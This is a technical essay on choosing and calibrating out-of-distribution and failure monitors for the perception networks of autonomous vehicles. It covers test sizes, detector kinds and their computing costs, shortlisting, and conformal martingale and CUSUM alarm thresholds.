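A test that allows no misses can also reject good detectors. A detector that misses 1 change in 1,000 has a tenth of the allowed 1% miss rate, but only a 12% chance of getting through all 2,100 scenes without a miss. With 628 scenes per condition and up to two misses allowed in each, its chance of passing rises to about 83%. This test needs about twice as many scenes, but it is no more likely to pass a detector that exceeds the 1% limit.

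A measured minimum sensitivity is also biased downwards. Suppose a detector truly catches 90% of each of five kinds of change and is tested on 20 independent scenes of each kind. By chance, some kinds will look worse than others, and the lowest of the five results will average about 82%. With ten kinds, it will average 79%. Testing more kinds of change thus tends to give a lower figure for the same detector, which makes minimum sensitivities hard to compare between tests that covered different numbers of kinds. Running more scenes of each kind reduces the bias. With 300 scenes of each of the five kinds, the average rises to 88%.

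Choosing the best of many designs creates the opposite bias, because the winning score is probably partly due to luck. The designer should test that design again on new scenes before quoting its score.

No number of test scenes can set an upper limit on how often the detector fails on changes outside the list. The 2,100 scenes, for example, would not show how it handles smoke or a cracked lens. Testing on one new road shows that the detector can respond to an unlisted change, but that road is only one example of unlimited possible changes.

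### Detecting a change or detecting a failure

All these tests count an alarm as correct if the image has changed. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should instead be judged by whether it catches the network's errors. They call this out-of-model-scope detection, where the model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) likewise defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is out of distribution.

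One of their examples is a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It got 94% of the original images right, 80% when they were twice as bright, and 55% when they were three times as bright. A detector that rejected every image at double brightness would discard four correct answers for each error it stopped. It would also accept the 6% of original images that the network got wrong.

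Guérin and colleagues then worked out how well a perfect OOD detector would catch errors. They could simulate one because they knew which test images came from outside the training distribution. They ran 54 tests, combining 27 sets of unusual images with two network designs. In the tests with unfamiliar classes of object, where the network cannot be right, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of all errors in most cases. It did worse on altered images and on images manipulated to fool the network.

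The gap would be much larger on the road, where unusual images are rarer than in these tests. If 1 image in 100 were three times as bright and the rest were unaltered, a perfect OOD detector would catch about 7% of that photograph-sorting network's errors, because the other 93% would occur on ordinary images.

The choice of score can also change which detector ranks best. When Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, the results for detecting unusual images did not match those for detecting errors. A designer who selects a detector by its score on unusual images may therefore choose the wrong one for detecting errors.

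Monitors trained on a network's past failures can do better than OOD methods on ordinary images. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict when an object-detection network would miss a person. Without a monitor, the network found 64.3% of the people in ordinary test photographs. When the monitor's threshold was set for a 5% false alarm rate, the network found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted. With three OOD methods used in the same way, it found only about 65%.

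Advani and colleagues found a smaller difference in a network that maps road lanes. They counted a frame as a failure if the average error in lane position exceeded 0.5 m. Their best novelty score, which measured how unusual the network's internal features were, predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.729. A monitor trained on failures reached 0.773 using the same features. A third monitor used only the lanes the network had drawn, including their shape and confidence, and reached 0.825. A simple check of the output can therefore predict failures better than a measure of novelty.

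The monitor in *Lost in Fog* (2026) compares a driving model's written reasoning for a clean image with its reasoning for the same image after noise or other damage. Under mild noise, it caught 78.7% of unsafe events with a 4.1% false alarm rate, but it missed more of these events under severe damage. The result shows that the reasoning contains a warning signal. It does not yet show that a car could use that signal, because a vehicle on the road has no clean copy of a damaged image.

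The runway study compares the two approaches directly and adds a third monitor, which checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the operational design domain. The table shows results for the 2,212 undamaged test images. The runway network made an error on 20.2% of them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft position and angle | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
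| Image properties (OOD) | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Network's internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

All percentages are shares of the full test set. Dario and colleagues call the three columns safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. The OOD detector and the monitor of internal values caught about the same number of errors, but the OOD detector rejected more than twice as many correct results. All three monitors together caught nearly half the errors but needlessly rejected almost a third of all images. Dario and colleagues consider such losses of availability too high for a safety-critical system.

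The order reversed on damaged images. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the runway network failed on 82% of images. The OOD detector caught every failure, while the monitor of internal values caught only about 6%. Dario and colleagues explain that a monitor tied closely to the network is affected by the same disturbances as the network. They recommend using the OOD detector first to filter out clearly unusual images, then using the monitor of internal values on the rest.

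The strongest argument for keeping an OOD detector is that a failure monitor learns from known failures or from the network's normal behaviour, and both may be poor guides in new conditions. Zimmermann and colleagues' results support this. Their monitor's lead of about 19 percentage points on ordinary photographs shrank to 1.4 points over the best OOD method across six unfamiliar kinds of image, and two OOD methods beat it on sketches. It still led by about 3 points on images of rain, snow and fog, the kind most relevant to driving.

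An alarm that counts as false under Guérin and colleagues' definition may still be a reasonable precaution outside the operational design domain, where, as Hodge and colleagues point out, safety guarantees cannot be assumed. If a network gives a correct answer in fog it was never tested in, the manufacturer still has no evidence for its safety case that the next answer will be correct. The argument is weaker for an unusual image inside the domain, where the manufacturer does have evidence about the network. Such alarms can also be frequent. In the densest fog of the runway study, the OOD detector flagged 95% of the images, although the network got 71% of them right. Dario and colleagues accept this because such conditions are rare, but a car in a foggy valley could spend whole mornings in fallback.

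An alarm can also be useful before any error occurs. If rain is getting heavier, an alarm can let the car slow down while its perception network still works. A test that counts an alarm as correct only when the network makes an error on the current image would count this one as false.

Failure can be as hard to define as novelty. Guérin and colleagues call their definition unambiguous, which is true for a network that names the object in a photograph. But a network's estimate of a steering angle or lane position is always slightly wrong, so someone must decide how much error counts as failure. When Advani and colleagues raised their error limit from 0.3 m to 0.75 m, the share of frames counted as failures fell from 80% to 14%.

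A tester can combine the two approaches by running the perception network on every test scene and recording whether the conditions changed and whether the network failed. The share of failures caught at the permitted false alarm rate is the better basis for choosing between detectors, because the network's failures are what endanger the vehicle. A minimum sensitivity is still a useful requirement, but it can differ between conditions. A detector for a network like YOLO11m, which coped with fog but failed at night, must be highly sensitive to darkness, while a missed alarm in fog would usually do little harm.

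## Shortlisting detectors: how each kind works and what it costs

The perception network already processes every camera image once, in what engineers call a forward pass. The image enters the first layer, each layer transforms the numbers it receives, and the last layer produces the output. The forward pass is a convenient unit for measuring how much computation a detector needs. Some detectors reuse numbers from the perception network's own pass and add very little computation. Others need more passes through the same network, or a separate network.

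| Kind of detector | Work added for each image | Main practical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Output scores | a few operations on the class scores | the network must output class scores |
| Feature distances | distances to class averages or to stored training images | memory, and numerical trouble with many classes |
| Gradients and perturbations | a backward pass, often a second forward pass | time |
| Gram matrices | products of every pair of channels in a layer | time and memory |
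| One-class network | a pass through a separate network | a second network to train and test |
| Autoencoder | an encoder, and for some scores a decoder | very simple images can score as ordinary |
| Optical flow | motion between images, then an encoder | it needs several images in a row |

### Scores from the network's outputs

A network that sorts images into C classes first produces one number per class, called a logit and written here as f₁ to f_C. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which serve as the network's confidence in each class:

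p_k = exp(f_k) / Σⱼ exp(f_j)

Three common detectors need only these numbers. In each formula, a higher score means a more unusual image.

- Maximum softmax: −max p_k
- Maximum logit: −max f_k
- Energy: −log Σⱼ exp(f_j)

Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so it discards their overall level. If one image produces the logits 10, 5 and 1, and another produces 6, 1 and −3, the top confidence is 99.3% for both because the gaps are the same. But the second image matches every class less strongly, which can be a sign that it lacks the features the network learned. The maximum-logit detector scores the first image −10 and the second −6, and the energy detector scores them −10.01 and −6.01, so both rank the second image as more unusual.

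These scores add almost no computing time. In *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023) timed several detectors on four networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. With softmax or energy, the whole calculation, including the classifier's own forward pass, took as long as 1.00 to 1.05 forward passes.

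Two refinements need a little more computation. ReAct caps abnormally high values inside the network before calculating the score, because unusual images often cause them. ViM adds a logit for "unfamiliar", calculated from the part of the network's internal values for the image that lies outside the directions in which the training images mostly vary.

None of this works for DAVE-II, which outputs a steering value and no class scores. Object detection networks give class scores, but only for the boxes they draw. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by retraining the perception network. They used an image generator to add unusual objects, such as animals and household items, to street scenes, and trained the network to draw boxes around them as one additional class.

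On a test set with 557 road obstacles, the retrained network found 85%. The same kind of network trained without the painted objects found 25%, and VOS, a method that scores the boxes a network draws, found 3%. The retrained network also drew more false boxes (471, compared with 144 and 17 respectively), and its accuracy on ordinary objects fell from 42.2 to 40.6 out of 100. The method adds no separate branch at run time, but the manufacturer has to repeat its safety tests on the changed perception network. Because the method detects unfamiliar objects, it can't replace a detector of rain or darkness.

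### Distances between features

The values inside a network, often taken from the layer just before the logits, are called features. Training images of one class form a cloud in the space of features, and an image far from every cloud is probably unusual. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far:

d(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here z is the image's features and μ_c is the average features of class c. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies in training and which features vary together. If two independent features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a departure of 5 from the average adds 0.25 to the distance for the first and 25 for the second. For a network without classes, a designer can use one average for all training images.

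The computing time depends on the network. Dadalto and colleagues measured it at 1.18 forward passes on ResNet-50, 1.54 on DenseNet-121 and 2.12 on ViT-B-16, a vision transformer. They call their timing a naive benchmark and expect that faster code exists.

Running time also depends on the version of the detector. The original Mahalanobis method combines distances from several layers, and it also alters the image slightly and runs it through the network again. Berglind, Das and colleagues (2022), in *XOOD*, ran modified code for the method on a graphics processor (GPU). Classifying 10,000 small images with a ResNet34 network took 1.45 seconds without the detector and 20.25 seconds with it, or 14 times as long. A published running time for "Mahalanobis" is therefore of little use unless the designer knows which version and code produced it.

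The method also needs the inverse of Σ, and this calculation becomes numerically unstable when some features nearly duplicate others. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) reports numerical problems with the method at 1,000 classes.

Berglind and colleagues' own detector, XOOD-M, reduces both problems. It keeps only the lowest and highest values entering each activation layer, which keeps the matrix small. It also adds a constant to the matrix's diagonal, which makes the inverse stable. Processing the 10,000 images took 1.99 seconds, 37% longer than classification alone. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, XOOD-M detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.991 for the original method. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training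 images, XOOD-M scored 0.801 and the original method 0.882.

Nearest-neighbour detectors make no assumption about how features are distributed. They store the features of training images, scale each image's feature vector to length 1, and score a new image by its distance to the k-th closest stored one. Dadalto and colleagues used k = 10 and kept 1% of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. At 2,048 features per image and four bytes per feature, this sample takes up about 105 MB, whereas the full set would take up more than 10 GB. Comparing a new image with the whole sample takes about 26 million multiplications, less than 1% of a ResNet-50 forward pass.

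According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of stored images, so memory is likely to be a tighter limit than search time in a car. Designers can probably drop most video frames from the stored set with little loss in detection quality, because successive frames are so similar.

All feature distances fail if the network's learned features leave out whatever makes an image unusual, as happened with the dogs and cats in the test by Li, Lu and colleagues.

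### The same detector on different networks

Dadalto and colleagues also compared the accuracy of twelve existing detectors on five ImageNet networks. The table shows AUROCs for seven of those detectors on three of the networks, averaged over four sets of unusual photographs. The Mahalanobis detector in this comparison used one layer of each network.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV3 | ViT-B-16 |
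|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.828 | 0.818 | 0.831 |
| Maximum logit | 0.870 | 0.810 | 0.857 |
| Energy | 0.870 | 0.786 | 0.743 |
| ReAct | 0.930 | 0.771 | 0.815 |
| ViM | 0.859 | 0.708 | 0.876 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.635 | 0.658 | 0.882 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.909 | 0.737 | 0.834 |

Mahalanobis is the worst detector in the table on ResNet-50 and the best on ViT-B-16. ReAct is the best on ResNet-50 but scores below plain softmax on the other two networks. Softmax's score hardly changes from one network to another, and it is the best detector on MobileNetV3, a small network.

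Dadalto and colleagues' own detector compares an image's path through all the layers with the average path of the training images. It scored 0.945 on ResNet-50, 0.878 on MobileNetV3 and 0.868 on ViT-B-16, and took as long as 1.15 to 2.15 forward passes on the networks they timed.

A detector chosen from a published ranking may turn out to be the worst on the list when used with a different network. It is safer to shortlist several detectors that need little computation and test each with the vehicle's own perception network. The tests also need to cover changes in weather and lighting, because the unusual photographs in this comparison showed unfamiliar plants, places and textures instead.

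### Gradients and perturbations

ODIN adds two steps to the softmax score. After a first forward pass, a backward pass works through the network from output to input and calculates how each pixel would have to change to raise the network's top confidence. The detector shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in that direction:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log p_max(x))

A second forward pass on the altered image gives the final softmax score. Altering the image tends to separate the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. ODIN also divides all logits by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax, which makes the confidence values less extreme.

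Luan, Gu and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Timing Performance Benchmarking of Out-of-Distribution Detection Algorithms* that a backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass. ODIN therefore takes about as long as four forward passes. If the perception network takes 20 milliseconds, perception and detection together take about 80 milliseconds, which is too slow for a camera that delivers an image every 50 milliseconds.

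Using the temperature alone adds almost no computation. Dadalto and colleagues set the pixel shift to zero, which makes the extra passes unnecessary, and used a temperature of 1,000. This version scored higher than plain softmax on ResNet-50 (0.859 against 0.828) but lower on ViT-B-16 (0.797 against 0.831).

GradNorm needs a backward pass but no second forward pass. It measures how strongly the network's weights would have to change to make the output equally confident in every class, and this number tends to be larger for familiar images. Its AUROC was 0.902 on ResNet-50 and 0.725 on MobileNetV3. Before shortlisting either method, a designer should check that the vehicle's software can run backward passes, since many tools for embedded computers support only forward passes.

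### Gram matrices

Each layer of an image network has many channels, each responding to a different pattern across the image. A Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of channels responds together. Computing it for a layer with n channels of m values each takes about n² × m multiplications. With 512 channels, the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries.

The detector raises the channel values to several powers, calculates a matrix for each power, and compares every entry with the lowest and highest values seen in training. It rates an image as more unusual when more entries fall outside their range or fall further outside it. This can reveal an odd combination of patterns even if each pattern is familiar, and it needs no examples of unusual images. But it is slow. In Berglind and colleagues' test, it took 28.7 seconds for the 10,000 images, nearly 20 times as long as classification alone.

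### One-class networks and autoencoders

A separate network can monitor any perception system, including one that outputs only a steering angle. It can also use smaller images than the perception network, which saves time.

Deep SVDD trains such a network, φ, to map all training images close to one point c. The score for a new image is its squared distance from that point:

score(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

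*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) groups Deep SVDD with the feature-based detectors. Training can fail if the network φ learns to map every image to the centre point c, which gives a perfect training score but detects nothing. Developers prevent this by fixing c in advance and leaving out the constant terms that would let the network ignore its input. At run time the detector needs one forward pass through φ, so the computation required depends on the size of network the developer chooses.

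In an autoencoder, an encoder compresses the image into a small set of latent variables, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. An autoencoder trained on ordinary scenes should rebuild such scenes well and unusual ones badly, so the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and the copy can serve as the score.

A variational autoencoder makes a cheaper score possible. Its encoder gives each latent variable a mean μ and a variance σ², and training pulls these towards a standard bell curve. The distance from that curve, known as the KL divergence, is

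½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The KL divergence of a latent variable's distribution from a standard normal is 0 when the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, and 4.5 if the mean moves to 3. The detector can compare these values with the ones from ordinary images without running the decoder. The β-VAE detector of Ramakrishna and colleagues works this way.

*Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (Feng, Ng and Easwaran, 2021) compares two detectors on a desktop workstation, using images of 120 by 160 pixels. A reconstruction detector took 12.7 milliseconds and 47 MB of memory, while a β-VAE detector that uses only the encoder took 7.2 milliseconds and 14 MB.

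Reconstruction-based detectors can miss unfamiliar images that are simple, because simple images are easy to rebuild even if they look nothing like the training data. When Feng and colleagues trained an autoencoder on handwritten Japanese characters and tested it on handwritten digits, the AUROC was 0.504, close to chance. Fog creates a similar risk on the road because it removes detail, which simplifies the image.

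Feng and colleagues corrected this by raising the score of any image with lower entropy (less varied pixels) than the training images. This increased the AUROC for the digits to 0.939. In driving scenes, with the threshold set to catch 95% of unusual images, it improved F1 from 0.690 to 0.810 for simulated darkness and from 0.761 to 0.861 for fog added to real video. It did not help with fog in the simulator (0.682 against 0.689). Anyone who implements the correction should follow the paper's description rather than its printed formula, which multiplies the score by the smaller of 1 and the entropy ratio and so would leave simple images unchanged.

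### Optical flow

The detectors described so far score one image at a time, so they can't distinguish a car that suddenly swerves into the lane from any other car. Feng and colleagues built a detector for unusual motion. It calculates the optical flow, or how far and in which direction each part of the picture has moved since the previous image. Seven consecutive images give six flow fields. The detector splits these into horizontal and vertical motion, each of which a separate small encoder compresses into 12 latent variables. The score is the sum of the two encoders' KL divergences.

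On the workstation this took 7.6 milliseconds, of which 3.7 went to preparing the image and calculating the flow and 3.9 to running the encoders. Each new image requires only one new flow field, since the detector can reuse the previous five. If the camera drops a frame, the stored fields no longer form an unbroken sequence, so the detector has to calculate all six, which raises the total to 26.3 milliseconds. At 25 frames a second, the seven images span 240 milliseconds, so a new kind of motion takes about that long to fill the detector's window.

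The longer window improves precision enough to justify the delay. When trained on real video and tested on hazardous motion in a simulator, the detector had a precision of 0.372 at 95% sensitivity with one flow field and 0.792 with six.

Because flow leaves out most of the background, the detector also worked well in new surroundings. Feng and colleagues trained detectors on simulated scenes and tested them on real video, and vice versa. The two autoencoders that work on the images themselves had an AUROC of around 0.5 or lower in six of eight such tests. The flow detector's AUROC never fell by more than 0.064. Performance in new surroundings matters to a manufacturer that collects its training data in one city and sells cars in another.

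Feng and colleagues found that fog hardly changes the flow, so a flow detector is a poor choice for detecting fog. They proposed their entropy-corrected autoencoder for visibility and the flow detector for motion. A vehicle that needs both detectors must have enough computing power to run both.

### Accuracy against time

Luan and colleagues compared the accuracy and speed of 13 detectors that work with an already trained classifier. They left out autoencoders because the computing requirements of these detectors depend mostly on how large the developer makes them. They used two classifiers: LeNet, a very small network, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They ran each classifier on a powerful workstation and on a Jetson Nano, a small embedded computer with 2 GB of memory, and measured each machine's CPU and GPU separately.

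No detector beat all the others, and longer computation did not reliably improve accuracy. Softmax, energy, maximum logit, ViM and ReAct had relatively high AUROCs and short computation times, and Luan and colleagues call them safe choices for most uses. Nearest neighbours, Gram matrices and Mahalanobis generally reached high AUROCs too, but took much longer. Gram matrices ran out of memory on the Jetson Nano with CIFAR-10.

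Gram's accuracy also depended on the kind of images it had to detect. With the digit classifier, it had the highest AUROC of all the detectors on images very different from digits, such as textures and landscapes. On images closer to digits, such as letters and small pictures of clothes, it had the lowest AUROC and took the longest when the classifier ran on a GPU.

The detectors' speed ranking depended on the processor. On CPUs, Mahalanobis and ODIN were among the slowest because of their extra passes. A GPU speeds up those passes, so with the digit classifier on a GPU, the slowest three were instead Gram, GradNorm and nearest neighbours. Some detectors ran partly on the CPU even when the classifier ran on the GPU, so with a small, fast network, the detector could account for almost all of the computing time.

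These results help a designer draw up a shortlist, but the measured times do not apply to a vehicle. A camera image of 1,280 by 720 pixels has 900 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 by 32. The code was in Python, which is slower than the compiled code a vehicle would use. Neither classifier was related to driving, and none of the unusual sets consisted of images of rain or darkness.

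The times are also averages over batches of images that the computer processes together, 128 at a time for MNIST and 32 for CIFAR-10. For example, if a GPU needs 64 milliseconds for a batch of 32 images and 10 milliseconds for a single image, the average is 2 milliseconds per image. But a car that checks each image as it arrives waits 10 milliseconds. Collecting a full batch would take much longer, since a camera with 20 frames a second needs 1.6 seconds to supply 32 images. A vehicle's designer needs processing times for single images, including the slowest times.

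Tests on driving images in 2026 have since given a clearer ranking. They compared nine detectors on simulated and real road scenes, with three artificial weather effects and four kinds of adversarial attack (changes made to an image to fool a network). Distance-based detectors were the most accurate overall and the most consistent, with density-based detectors close behind. Density-based detectors fit a probability model to the training data and flag images to which it assigns a low density, as *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) explains. The performance of detectors that use reconstruction error or generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, varied more from one kind of change to another.

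This is a good reason to shortlist a distance-based detector for a steering network, which doesn't output class scores. It doesn't show whether distances are worth the extra computation for a network that does, because the nine detectors did not include softmax, energy or maximum logit.

### Monitors that need no access to the network's interior

The lane-mapping test by Advani and colleagues gives reason to doubt that the inside of a network holds warning signs that its output lacks, as feature-based detectors assume. The monitor that predicted failures best used only the lanes the network drew, with an AUROC of 0.825. The best combination of internal features scored 0.780, and adding those features to the lane-only monitor did not help (0.811).

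The same comparison was also run on a network that plans the car's path, where a failure meant that the planned path differed from a human driver's by more than 2 m on average over three seconds. A monitor of the network's internal features scored 0.868, and one that used the planned path, the car's own motion and the driving command scored 0.924. As before, adding the internal features to the second monitor did not improve its score.

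The planning result is less surprising than it looks, because the winning monitor had access to the planned path, which the definition of failure depends on. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using failures that depend on information the monitor lacked. The monitor still led, 0.818 to 0.780, for paths that touched the edge of the road, but the two were level at about 0.70 for paths that came within 1 m of another road user.

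The winning monitor also needs very little computation. Its two small layers process 24 input numbers with about 11,000 multiplications, compared with billions for a typical image network. This makes it a good first one to test for any designer considering a feature-based monitor.

These monitors do not replace an OOD detector, because they were trained on labelled failures and Advani and colleagues tested them only on the datasets they were trained on. But pure novelty scores had little value in the planning test. Two of them, based on image features and on the network's top-down view of the scene, had AUROCs of 0.500 and 0.526 for predicting a large path error or a collision, where 0.5 is chance. In ordinary driving, an unusual scene was evidently no more likely than a familiar one to produce a bad plan.

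### Discarding dominated designs

The designer first removes every detector that cannot run in the vehicle, for example because it needs class scores that the network does not produce or more memory than the computer has. The designer then tests the rest on the same computer and the same scenes, one image at a time, and removes those that exceed a fixed limit on response time or false alarms, or fall below a fixed minimum sensitivity.

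Some of the remaining detectors are dominated, meaning that another detector is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A designer who cares only about those measures can drop the dominated detectors without deciding how to trade milliseconds against missed alarms. The order of comparison doesn't matter, because if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C.

The table gives the F1-score that Feng and colleagues measured for each detector, with its threshold set to catch 95% of the unusual images. "Added rain" means rain that they drew onto dry scenes.

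| Detector | Time | Memory | Hazardous motion | Simulated rain | Added rain, simulator | Added rain, real video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 12.7 ms | 47.2 MB | 0.560 | 0.760 | 0.666 | 0.775 |
| Encoder only | 7.2 ms | 14.3 MB | 0.576 | 0.735 | 0.647 | 0.659 |
| Optical flow | 7.6 ms | 8.8 MB | 0.644 | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.819 |

Optical flow dominates reconstruction because it is better in every column. It does not dominate the encoder-only detector, which is 0.4 milliseconds faster, but that difference doesn't matter in practice if the camera delivers an image every 50 milliseconds. If the designer decides beforehand to treat times within 1 millisecond as equal, optical flow dominates both.

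The result depends on the measures used. If the table listed each detector's slowest time instead of its average, the entry for optical flow would be 26.3 milliseconds, its time after a dropped frame, and reconstruction would no longer be dominated. Reconstruction would also stay on the shortlist if AUROC replaced F1, because it scored 0.871 on the real video and optical flow scored 0.834. The table has no column for fog, which the optical flow detector is likely to miss. It needs a column for every kind of change that matters on the vehicle's routes, or the designer may reject the only detector that responds to one of them.

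Too many columns cause the opposite problem: hardly any detector is beaten by another on every measure, so the list stays long. If two detectors were equally good and their results differed only by chance, one would beat the other on both of two independent measures half the time, but on all of six only about 3% of the time. It is better to use one measure of quality for each kind of change than to list overlapping measures such as AUROC, F1 and precision side by side.

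A small lead can also be due to chance. A detector that trails by 0.01 in 20 test scenes may lead in the next 20, so the designer should discard it only if the gap is larger than the uncertainty calculated by scene. The designer must also repeat the comparison if the vehicle's computer changes, because moving from a CPU to a GPU can make the slower detector the faster one.

The shortlist should also include pairs of detectors. Running the flow detector and then the reconstruction detector would take about 20 milliseconds on Feng and colleagues' workstation, which is less than the 50 milliseconds between images at 20 frames a second. If either detector can trigger an alarm, the pair catches everything that either would catch alone, but its false alarm rate can be as high as the sum of their individual rates. A detector that is dominated on its own can still be the better partner if it catches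 what the other one misses, so the designer should test promising pairs before discarding their members.

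## Setting thresholds and time windows: fewer false alarms or an earlier warning

The simplest alarm rule compares the score of each image with a threshold. At 20 images a second, that means 72,000 comparisons an hour, any of which could raise a false alarm, and the scores of ordinary and changed images usually overlap. In *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) extended their earlier study of rain and emergency braking. They point out that some overlap is inevitable when rain builds up gradually. For one of their detectors the overlap was about 32%, so any threshold on single images would have caused many errors. False alarms fell to almost zero once the detector accumulated evidence over time.

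Ramakrishna and colleagues do this by turning each score into a p-value, combining the p-values of the latest 20 images into one number, and adding up that number from frame to frame.

### From a score to a p-value

A conformal p-value is the share of calibration images whose scores are at least as high as the new image's score. With n calibration images it is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ the new score) / (n + 1)

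Suppose 59 of 2,000 calibration images score at least as high as the new one. Then p = 60 / 2,001, or about 0.03. If the new image is ordinary, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, apart from rounding, so a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time. This holds for any kind of score, which makes p-values easier to interpret than raw distances or reconstruction errors.

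The added 1s count the new image itself. Both Vanderbilt teams (Ramakrishna and colleagues, and Cai and Koutsoukos) print the formula without them. An image that scores above the whole calibration set then gets a p-value of zero, which makes the combined evidence in the next step infinite, so one odd image could trigger an alarm on its own.

With the correction, the smallest possible p-value for 2,000 calibration images is 1 / 2,001. A rule based on single p-values therefore cannot have a false alarm rate below about 1 in 2,000, or 36 false alarms an hour at 20 images a second. To get down to one an hour, it would need about 72,000 calibration images.

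### Combining a window of images

The next step is to compute a martingale, a quantity that behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler bets that the p-values will be small, and each new p-value multiplies the money by ε p^(ε−1), where ε, between 0 and 1, sets how boldly the gambler bets. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the p-values are evenly spread, the gambler neither gains nor loses on average, so a large gain is evidence that they are not evenly spread.

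To avoid having to choose ε, both teams average over all its values. For a window of the last M images, the martingale is

M_t = ∫₀¹ ∏ ε pᵢ^(ε−1) dε

where the product runs over the M p-values in the window. It can grow extremely fast, so they work with its logarithm. The result depends only on the product of the p-values, and hence on their geometric mean. The table shows the natural logarithm for a window of 20 images.

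| Geometric mean of the 20 p-values | Log of the martingale |
|---|---|
| 0.37 (typical of ordinary images) | −1.4 |
| 0.10 | 8 |
| 0.06 | 14 |
| 0.038 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 39 |

One extremely unusual image has little effect on the logarithm. If it has the smallest possible p-value and the other 19 images are typical, the logarithm rises only from −1.4 to −0.1. Twenty mildly unusual images, each with a p-value of 0.05, raise it to 16.

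### What video does to the guarantee

The even spread of p-values depends on exchangeability, meaning that the images are equally likely to arrive in any order. Video breaks this assumption because each image closely resembles the one before. A car that passes an odd but harmless billboard gets a run of small p-values, so the same billboard raises the martingale many times. Cai and Koutsoukos warn that a martingale over the whole drive would keep growing even in ordinary conditions.

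A short window limits how long a misleading image can affect the result, because each image stops counting after M frames. In one ordinary run, the autoencoder reproduced a speed-limit sign badly and the evidence rose, but it fell again once the car had passed the sign.

The two teams justify the window by assuming that the images within it differ mainly by random noise and can therefore be treated as exchangeable. This is doubtful, since neighbouring images are the most alike. In their 2022 article, Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the p-values in the window are not guaranteed to be independent or evenly spread. To choose the window length, they measured how the correlation between scores changed with the number of frames separating them. In the braking tests, the average correlation fell below 0.1 for scores more than nine frames apart, so they used windows of ten or more frames for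 their illustrations.

The calibration images can cause a similar problem. Cai and Koutsoukos shuffled their images before splitting them into training and calibration sets, so many calibration images must have had near-copies in the training set. A network tends to score such images as unusually normal, so ordinary images from a new street look suspicious by comparison. Splitting by drive is safer, as it is for test images.

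### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum, often called CUSUM, is a method from industrial quality control that E. S. Page published in 1954. Ramakrishna and colleagues update a running total S with each image:

S(t+1) = max(0, S(t) + x(t) − ω)

Here x(t) is the log of the martingale and ω is an offset that the designer chooses. The total S rises when x is above ω and falls when x is below it. S never drops below zero, so hours of uneventful driving cannot build up a negative total that would delay a later alarm. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ.

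They set ω = 14 and τ = 100. If x stays at 20 after a change, S rises by 6 per frame and passes τ after 17 frames, at 102. With ω = 10, S rises by 10 per frame and the alarm comes after 11 frames, about half a second sooner at their 13 images a second.

The lower offset also makes the detector more prone to false alarms. Suppose an unusual but harmless street keeps x at 12. With ω = 14, the total stays at zero however long the street is, but with ω = 10 it grows by 2 per frame and causes a false alarm after 51 frames, or about four seconds. The table also includes two cases, calculated from the martingale formula, in which changed images gradually replace the typical images that fill the window.

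| What happens | Alarm with ω = 14 | Alarm with ω = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| x steady at 20 | frame 17 | frame 11 |
| Harmless street, x steady at 12 | never | frame 51 |
| Sudden extreme change, every p-value 1 / 2,001 | frame 12 | frame 11 |
| Sudden mild change, every p-value 0.05 | frame 63 | frame 33 |

The result for a sudden extreme change is close to the average delay of 12.6 frames that Ramakrishna and colleagues measured. Lowering ω shortens the delay by only one frame in that case, because most of the delay comes from filling the window, but by 30 frames for the mild change. A designer should therefore choose ω based on the weakest change that matters, and leave it high if only drastic changes endanger the vehicle.

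Halving the threshold τ to 50, with ω still at 14, brings the alarm for a steady input of 20 forward from frame 17 to frame 9. The harmless street still causes no alarm, but four frames at x = 30 now do, because they raise S to 64. Broadly, ω sets how unusual a scene can remain indefinitely without causing an alarm, and τ sets how much excess over ω can accumulate before the alarm is raised.

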